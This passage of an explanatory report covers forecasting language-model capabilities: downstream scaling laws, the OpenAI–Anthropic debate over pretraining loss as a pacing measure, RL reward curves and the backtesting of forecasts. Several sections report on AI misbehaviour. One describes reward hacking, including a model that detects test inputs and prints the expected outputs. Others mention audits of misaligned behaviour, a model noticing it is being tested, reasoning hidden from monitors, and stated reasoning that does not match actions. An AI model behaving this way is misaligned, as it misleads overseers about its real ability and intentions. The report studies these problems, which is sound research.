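to models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, where C is the training compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The prediction shown in the report, for the third-easiest group, was close. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

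The same report includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, ignoring how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The HumanEval result therefore showed that OpenAI could forecast some scores, on problems it had chosen partly because it could measure small models' performance on them.

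Forecasting the score from compute without using the loss is now called the direct method. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) made the case for it in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. If the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed, they found, a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks:

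−ln(accuracy) = A·C^(−α)

They tested it on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and it extrapolated better than the two-step method. They attribute the improvement to avoiding the two-step method's compounding errors, the same problem that appeared on ARC-Challenge. They also give longer formulas for runs with different numbers of tokens per parameter and for models that make several attempts at each problem.

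Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In their comparison, predicting accuracy in a single step helped on some tasks, but two steps worked better on MMLU and HellaSwag. The studies used different formulas, ladders and target models, so neither result shows which method will work better on a new ladder. A developer can compare the methods by holding back the ladder's largest runs as a test, as when choosing a formula for loss.

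The direct formula assumes a ceiling of 100%, which accuracy approaches as compute grows. Suppose a model scores 40% with 10^20 FLOP and 50% with 10^21. The formula then predicts 59% at 10^22 and 80% at 10^25. If wrong answer keys or unclear questions limit the best possible score to 80%, the same kind of power law applied to accuracy divided by 0.8 fits both points exactly and predicts 58% at 10^22 and 72% at 10^25. The two forecasts would be hard to tell apart after one more tenfold increase in compute, but after four they would differ by more than 7 points.

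### How often the simple pattern holds

Two pretrained models with the same pretraining loss tend to have similar task scores, even if one is larger and the other has seen more text. Many forecasts of scores depend on this pattern, which lets a forecaster treat loss as a summary of everything that happened in pretraining. Several research groups found that scores followed a straight line once they transformed the loss, for example by exponentiating it.

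Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to check how common this is. They found a close linear fit on 18, or 39%. On the other 28, some scores got worse as loss improved, some rose and fell, some were too noisy or had no trend, and some stayed flat before a sudden rise.

That figure is a reason not to assume a straight line, but it doesn't mean that 61% of tasks are unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues count sudden rises as irregular because a sigmoid is difficult to extrapolate, whereas Bhagia and colleagues fit a sigmoid to every task. A trend can also look flat because the models studied cover too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models but a clearer trend in another that covered a wider range.

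The choice of test text can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. Gadre and colleagues trained models on different collections of web text, including two called C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on the two collections showed the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag scores. When they measured loss on computer code instead, C4 seemed clearly better. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the test text from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

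Seemingly minor details of a benchmark can also affect how scores scale. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in two research projects, and three scaled differently between them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other, where the questions had more answer options. Model design and question format also differed, so the number of options may not be the cause. Either way, a scaling law published for a benchmark may not apply to another laboratory's version of it.

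In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) responded to this variety by replacing fixed formulas with a network trained on public checkpoints. It predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracies so far and its losses on individual tokens. Averaging the token losses would discard information, because two models with the same average can be good at different tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for logistic curves. It also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data.

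The network can learn that scores on some tasks rise and then fall, which no single sigmoid can represent. But it depends on new models behaving like earlier ones, as do the forecasters that learn from past learning curves.

### OpenAI's case for tracking pretraining loss

The relationship between loss and capability became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. The companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

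Pachocki argues mainly that loss remains informative while benchmarks become obsolete. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most modern tests would have been pointless for the earlier models. Loss also reflects general ability, including abilities that nobody has thought of testing. And a company can measure loss before beginning reinforcement learning.

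He supports this with a list of abilities that came with lower losses. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 nats on the company's code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, models became powerful at cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began with a model at about 0.76.

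Pachocki also says that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the graph. The list therefore records what happened but doesn't provide a way to predict the next ability. thezvi adds that a correlation between loss and mathematical ability is weak evidence that one caused the other, because nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

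OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 nats, but Pachocki says he doesn't know what they will be. The date OpenAI will reach that range is easier to estimate, though it depends on how fast loss keeps falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the exchange. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or almost a year and a half at the older one.

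Some of the apparent acceleration could be a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though thezvi himself doubts it, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small. The graph also may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a loss of 0.904 per new token equals 0.859 per old one, and the switch would hide real progress. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which would remove most of this problem.

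OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, like the one he saw in mathematics. In that case, a forecast based on the recent slope would underestimate the pace of progress.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as the basis for a limit.

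His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, he compared losses with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic has an internal version, called AECI. 机器之心 and another Chinese outlet, IT之家, report the same figures from his article, apart from rounding:

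| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses come from different measurements, so they can only be compared within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 nats and the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 nats would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

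This is strong evidence against predicting a finished model's abilities from its pretraining loss alone. It is consistent with the observation that pretrained models with equal loss have similar scores, since the finished models differ in their post-training. Pachocki had listed the same weakness in his article, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing) greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity.

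According to 机器之心, Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. The final product might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower its ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

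He also argues that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because mistakes in the reward can teach a model to pursue scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models from the same period, the larger models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

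OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor the written reasoning see less of the model's reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks stronger models can also serve as better monitors. On balance, he considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk.

The two proposals are closer than this argument suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity together with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Both prefer loss to training compute as a sign of capability. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, because better methods had reduced the compute needed. A law that predicts scores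 directly from compute applies only while training methods stay the same, and at these companies they were changing within months.

The figures that 机器之心 gives for Anthropic's 2026 models allow a rough test of how well loss predicts AECI when post-training methods are presumably more alike:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
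| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line through the four released models predicts an AECI of about 188 for the November model, which is 1.8 points too high. Assuming no improvement over Fable 5.2 gives a prediction 6.9 points too low, so the line has a skill score of about 0.74. For the September model, the line's prediction is 2.4 points too high, no better than assuming no improvement. The August model has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scores 3.6 points lower.

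## Predicting gains from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Models with the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities after post-training, so a developer needs a separate forecast for that stage. A forecaster can extend the learning curve from reinforcement learning (RL) in much the same way as a loss curve, and can also make some predictions by testing the model before RL begins. Short-range forecasts have worked fairly well, but the performance ceiling is hard to estimate and depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

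### Why researchers fit a sigmoid

In RL on mathematics problems, a program typically checks the final answer of each attempt. The average reward is then the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so a formula without a ceiling will eventually predict impossible values.

Progress also tends to be slow when the model's success rate is close to 0% or 100%. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward differs from the average for that problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail every attempt 85% of the time, while a model that has a 50% chance will almost always get a mix of successes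 and failures.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of training with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness. The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, with a starting score added. Far beyond the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling approximately follows a power law, with each doubling of compute multiplying it by about 2^(−B).

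### Two ceilings with the same early curve

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.20 and B is 1. These two sigmoids are hard to tell apart for the first 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 0.80, midpoint 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 80,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

If the ceiling is 0.60, the run at 10,000 hours is halfway from its starting point to the ceiling and will gain another 0.16 by 80,000 hours. If the ceiling is 0.80, the run is only a third of the way there and will gain another 0.28.

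Forecasting is harder if the forecaster also has to estimate B. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.80, a midpoint of 22,600 hours and a B of 0.85 stays within about 0.003 of the lower curve at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 hours, then reaches 0.65 at 80,000. Even if the developer uses 16,000 attempts for each measurement of the pass rate, the standard error can be almost 0.004, which is larger than the gap between the curves at those first three points.

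### The 100,000-hour test

Khatri and colleagues tested how well such forecasts work, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 of them out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the held-out problems 16 times, and its average pass rate became one point on the curve. The researchers tried different design choices in shorter runs, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

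They normally leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, out of the fit. The pass rate rises almost in a straight line during this period and follows the sigmoid only afterwards. With unstable recipes, it can also flatten early or fluctuate for a while. In the longest run, the estimated ceiling was 0.645 with or without the early part.

For that run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The pass rate levelled off near 0.65, very close to the estimated ceiling. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.00, which fell to 0.74 when the first 5,000 hours were left out. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as hours 30,000 to 60,000. The researchers also extended the curve for a larger mixture-of-experts model from 16,000 to 45,000 hours and report that it again closely matched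 the measurements. They give no numerical forecast error for either run.

These tests were easier than the amounts of compute suggest. With a fitted midpoint of 10,909 hours and a fitted B of 1.70, the long run had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours. Whatever the starting score, the curve could rise by at most about 0.03 between then and 100,000 hours, so a forecast that repeated the last value would also have been close. For the larger model, the corresponding limit was about 0.06. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

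The fitting program also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. The estimate of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limits probably didn't determine it. But they would make the estimate too low for a run whose true ceiling was 0.90. The study is good evidence that a sigmoid describes the flattening part of a stable run better than a power law does, but weaker evidence about forecasts made before the midpoint, where the two invented curves are hardest to tell apart.

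### How the recipe changes the ceiling

The same starting model can have different ceilings depending on how it is trained. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer with more precise numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, but it also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so the better recipe looked worse at first. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect.

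A developer who chooses between training recipes by their early rewards can pick the one that will end with the lower reward. Fitting a curve to each recipe's rewards helps only if both runs have gone far enough for their curves to start leveling off.

The effect of one design choice also depends on the others. When the researchers removed the components of ScaleRL one at a time, the ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, and the versions differed mostly in speed. Higher numerical precision had greatly improved the original recipe but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL.

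Some recipes never reach their fitted ceiling because training breaks down. A run based on the published DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers reached the length limit and were cut off. With ordinary batch sizes, training usually deteriorated once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off. ScaleRL kept this share below 5% for most of training. The fitted sigmoid can only rise, so a forecaster has to watch for breakdowns separately.

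### From step 200 to step 350

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on ordinary benchmarks instead of problems held back from the training set. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a public model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 programming problems in a second run. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

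The two formulas often gave almost identical curves up to step 200. After that, the mathematics run kept improving roughly as the log-linear curve predicted, while the run with programming problems levelled off and followed the sigmoid more closely on several tests. The forecasts worked better for mathematics benchmarks and for the average of five benchmarks than for programming and planning. The study plots these results as curves but does not report the forecast errors needed to calculate a skill score.

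Its fitted ceilings should be treated with caution. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the run with programming problems scored 36.7% at step 200. The sigmoid's ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured training in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when they measured it in steps. The same scores therefore gave a predicted gain from unlimited further training of either about 12 points or about 1 point. For the run trained on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling on the same benchmark was 100%, the highest value the fitting program allowed.

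Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model of RL, in which training shifts probability towards methods that work. In that model, each formula is a good approximation over a limited stretch of the curve. The derivation therefore supports short forecasts, but it doesn't show which ceiling is right.

### Predicting from the base model's attempts

Before RL begins, a developer can have the base model attempt each problem many times and calculate pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

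Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, while another always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 2%. With 32 attempts per problem, the first solves about 48% of the problems and the second still solves 2%. RL has successes to reinforce on every problem with the first model, but almost nothing to learn from with the second.

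Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this measure on early checkpoints. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and ran RL on them until the results stopped improving. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% at a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems.

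This makes pass@k a useful first test that takes little compute, but the evidence is more about final scores than gains. A stronger checkpoint would probably finish higher even if RL added the same amount to every checkpoint. For example, a version with 4 billion parameters scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after RL, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

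Chance also matters more at early checkpoints. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some RL runs failed to improve the model while others from the same checkpoint succeeded. Bansal and colleagues exclude the failed runs from the early results they highlight, so a developer with a single run should expect a wider range of outcomes than those results show.

### Which problems a new run will fix

An average can't show which problems RL will help with. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied this using 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models, most of them from public releases by different groups. It measured how much each version's pass rate had risen on each problem, concentrating on competition problems that the base models solved in fewer than about 10% of attempts.

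Separate runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. Duan compared one half of the runs with the other and estimated that a perfect predictor of this shared pattern would correlate at about 0.9 with the runs' average gains. Individual runs vary more, so the shared pattern accounts for only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for one base model and 36% for the other.

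To see what could predict a new run, Duan left out each run in turn and compared several predictors by their correlation with its gains:

| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of one checkpoint from an unrelated run | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Pass rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best measure taken from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The base-model measures included its pass rate and the probability it gave to a correct solution. The existing checkpoint did better than the best of these for 17 of the 18 runs. But some of its advantage comes from calculating every gain by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's pass rate. A chance error in that estimate makes the gains of different runs look more alike. With separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlation fell to 0.37 for the DeepSeek model and 0.28 for the Qwen model, both still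 higher than the alternatives.

Final accuracy was easier to predict than improvement. Measures available before training accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in improvement.

A developer about to train a base model again can use an old checkpoint to rank problems by likely improvement. The ranking doesn't give the size of the average gain, and it doesn't transfer well to another base model. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

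### Random rewards as a probe

RL can sometimes improve a model even when the rewards are random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose using this effect to measure what a model is ready to learn. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from the model's existing knowledge and the information in the prompt.

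Researchers ran 500 steps of RL on checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using artificial arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point on average. Near the end of the main pretraining stage, when accuracy started at 2.5%, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after the developers switched to more carefully chosen data, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average.

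The eight runs behind that last average varied widely, with four producing most of the improvement. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. One random-reward run would therefore be a poor basis for a forecast.

A model that responds weakly to random rewards can still improve with ordinary RL, as the jump of 79.5 points shows. The probe took as many steps as the training with correct rewards, so a developer who has an answer key could run a short trial with correct rewards instead. Random rewards may be more useful for research into how abilities develop, or for tasks without an answer key for training.

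The experiments show more clearly that current accuracy can be a poor basis for a forecast, because models with the same score can improve by very different amounts. Two checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL in chess

Researchers can repeat the whole training process on small chess models and check every move automatically. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on artificial examples of chess reasoning and used RL on puzzles.

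For a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after RL. The reward also rose faster in models that had seen more pretraining data, with the slope increasing roughly in proportion to the extra tokens. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same general pattern.

The chess law compares models after similar post-training, so the case of GPT-4o and o3 doesn't contradict it. Such a law can help developers divide compute between pretraining and RL if they keep the same RL recipe and refit the law for each new task. Other researchers can check such laws using *Chess-RL-Models*, a public collection of 680 checkpoints from 28 RL runs.

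### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

The gain from fine-tuning on example answers depends heavily on their source. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions, all written by a larger Qwen model. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 14.3% to 63.0%, while Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT improved only from 25.9% to 31.4%.

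They suggest that the solutions suited the Qwen model better because its teacher came from the same family. The Gemma model had also already been post-trained, so the comparison can't isolate the teacher's effect. Either way, a gain measured on one model poorly predicts the gain on another, even with identical data.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. The Gemma model's scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and the Qwen model's fell on 10. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen model's score dropped from 29.4% to 18.8%. A forecast that covers only the trained subject would miss these losses.

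The variety of examples matters too. Bansal and colleagues compared fine-tuning on one solution per problem with using all the solutions available, about 23 per problem. Direct RL gave a better pass@1 than fine-tuning on one solution, but fine-tuning on all the solutions beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32. A small trial with one solution per problem would have underestimated the gains from fine-tuning on the full dataset.

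### New abilities or greater reliability

Some researchers think RL mainly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do occasionally. Others think it can also teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If RL only improves reliability, the base model's pass@k for a very large k is a rough upper limit on the pass rate after RL. If RL adds abilities, that limit doesn't apply, and a flattened reward curve could rise again when the model discovers a new method.

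Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL on mathematics, with 1,024 attempts at each question. In BoxNet, the third test below, the model must plan how to move boxes to their targets.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
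| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The AIME 2024 result favours the reliability view, since the model answered more attempts correctly but solved fewer questions overall. The AIME 2025 and BoxNet results count against it. But each AIME set has only 30 questions, and pass@1024 changed by only two questions in each. For three of these four questions, the change came from one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

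A rise in pass@k doesn't by itself prove that RL has created a new ability. Cheng and colleagues propose a model of RL in which training keeps only the methods that work on most of the training problems and raises their probabilities in proportion. Suppose a base model uses method X 70% of the time, Y 25% and Z 5%, and only Z solves a certain problem. If training keeps Y and Z, the probability of Z rises from 5% to 17%. If training keeps X and Y, it falls to zero. The range of problems the model can solve increases in the first case and shrinks in the second, though neither involves a new method.

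They also examined which methods the model used. After RL, it used 2.66 different methods per question on average, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still have been able to use those methods, because a method it uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

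Gemma solved one box-moving problem in none of 1,024 attempts before RL and in 749 after RL on mathematics alone. Even this result can't show whether RL created a new ability or made a very rare one more common, because a model with a success rate of almost 0.3% could still fail all 1,024 times. In either case, the base model's results gave forecasters no sign of the gain.

The stage before RL can also affect the outcome. Bansal and colleagues found that applying RL directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they fine-tuned the checkpoint first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning may cause some of the narrowing that other researchers attribute to RL.

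Even if the reliability view is right, pass@k is too loose a limit for most forecasts. The Qwen model's pass@k on AIME 2024 was 51% with 16 attempts, 76% with 256 and 90% with 1,024, so the supposed limit depends on how many attempts the developer makes. On a test with four answer options, random guessing would find the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Training runs can also stop improving far below the limit, as when low-precision arithmetic held Khatri's model to a ceiling of 0.52.

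Other runs seem to plateau because the model didn't learn enough in pretraining. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used RL to teach general language models chess, with a specialised chess network grading each move. All the models plateaued far below expert level. The researchers found evidence that the models' understanding of chess was too poor for RL alone to correct. If so, adding more chess to pretraining might help more than a better reward or a longer RL run.

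### When reward rises but ability doesn't

RL increases whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Graders that give partial credit can reward simpler tricks. If the reward is the share of tests passed, and three of the ten tests expect the answer 0, a program that always prints 0 earns 0.3.

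Suppose a model truly solves a share p of its problems, and a share h of its failed attempts fool the grader. The measured pass rate is then p + (1 − p) × h. In this invented run, both kinds of success become more common:

| GPU-hours | Problems truly solved | Failed attempts that fool the grader | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 2% | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.46 |
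| 40,000 | 0.42 | 30% | 0.59 |

The measured pass rate rises by 0.29, but the model's real ability rises by only 0.12 and has almost stopped improving. A curve fitted to the measured rate would predict further large gains. That forecast could be accurate for the reward but badly wrong for the ability. If the developer later repairs the grader, the reward will suddenly fall even though the model is no worse at the task.

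Testing on held-out problems can reveal that a model has memorised the training problems, but it doesn't prevent this error if the same grader marks the answers. A trick that works on the grader will usually work on new problems too.

Reward can also stop tracking usefulness even when the model isn't cheating. In some of the small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled. The models may have specialised in one kind of problem. Duan found that part of the Qwen model's gain came from learning to finish with an answer in the required format, and limited the main analysis to problems where this mattered less. This gain is real, but it stops once nearly every answer has the right format.

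A reward based only on the final answer may also leave the reasoning unchecked. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that models fine-tuned to predict the best chess move played very well after RL, but gave reasoning that didn't match their moves. Models fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about equally well and gave reasoning that did match. The reward for the chosen move would not distinguish between the two kinds of model, although the difference matters to anyone who plans to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

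To forecast ability, a developer needs a second measure that the model hasn't been trained to satisfy, such as hidden tests or expert checks of a random sample of rewarded attempts. In the invented run, experts would find that about 29% of the rewarded attempts at 40,000 hours were false successes. Multiplying the measured pass rate of 0.59 by the remaining 71% gives the true rate of 0.42. Repeating the check at several checkpoints gives a corrected curve, which the developer can extrapolate instead of the reward.

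## How forecasts are tested and how well they have done

Researchers mostly test forecasting methods by giving them the beginning of a finished run and comparing their forecasts with how the run ended. In one test of 682 real runs, the best methods had about two thirds less error on smooth loss curves than a forecast that repeats the last observed value. They did much worse on rewards and on runs by ordinary users.

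### Backtesting

Backtesting means testing a method on past data as if the outcome were still unknown. The tester cuts the log of each finished run at a fixed point, gives the method only the part before the cut, and compares its forecast with the part after. The tester also applies the last-value forecast to the same runs, cut at the same point.

Information from the hidden part can leak into the forecast. Zhao and colleagues report that in their own test, for 232 runs from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, they used the complete log to describe the learning-rate schedule to the forecasters. The first 20% of the log would have indicated a different schedule for 118 of those runs. This leak may be fairly harmless, since whoever launches a run usually knows its planned schedule.

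Related runs can cause a larger error. Developers often train models in sweeps, which are groups of runs that differ only in a few settings, such as the learning rate, and the curves within a sweep can be very similar. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple method that finds the five past runs with the most similar early curves and averages how they continued. Its skill score on loss curves was 0.85 when the past runs included others from the same sweep, 0.57 when they did not, and 0.38 when they included none from the same source.

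The relevant score depends on the forecaster's situation. A developer in the middle of a sweep can learn from its finished runs, but someone trying a new recipe has no such runs and should expect a result closer to the lower scores.

### Working out a skill score

Suppose a forecast misses by 0.08 nats on average and the last-value forecast misses by 0.20. The skill score is 1 − 0.08/0.20, or 0.6, which means the forecast's average error is 60% smaller than the last-value forecast's. If the forecast had missed by 0.30, its score would be −0.5.

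A run with a large loss can dominate a plain average over runs, so Zhao and colleagues divide the two errors for each run and take the geometric mean of the ratios. If the forecasts above, with errors of 0.08 and 0.30, belong to two different runs, the ratios are 0.4 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is √(0.4 × 1.5), or 0.77, which gives a skill score of 0.23. Summing the errors before dividing would give a score of 1 − 0.38/0.40, or 0.05.

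However, a nearly perfect forecast can offset a very bad one in the geometric mean. Ratios of 0.01 and 4 give a skill score of 0.8, even though the second forecast had four times the error of assuming no change. It is therefore also useful to check how often a method did worse than the baseline.

The error for each run is itself an average over eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned training. A high score means the forecast followed the remaining curve well overall, but the error at the end of training may be larger than the average.

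### Checking the intervals

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside a forecast's interval. In this test it should be about 80%, because one result in ten should fall below the interval and one in ten above it. On a separate set of 350 runs, LC-PFN's intervals contained only 53% of results. On RL runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's intervals contained 85% and those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 69%.

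A forecaster can get high coverage by making every interval enormous, so testers also need a score that penalises width, usually the pinball loss. For the high value, a result that lies d above it adds 0.9·d to the loss, and a result that lies d below it adds 0.1·d. For the low value, the weights are swapped. Over many forecasts, the average loss for the high value is lowest when the result exceeds it one time in ten.

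### Ranking runs and predicting their final level

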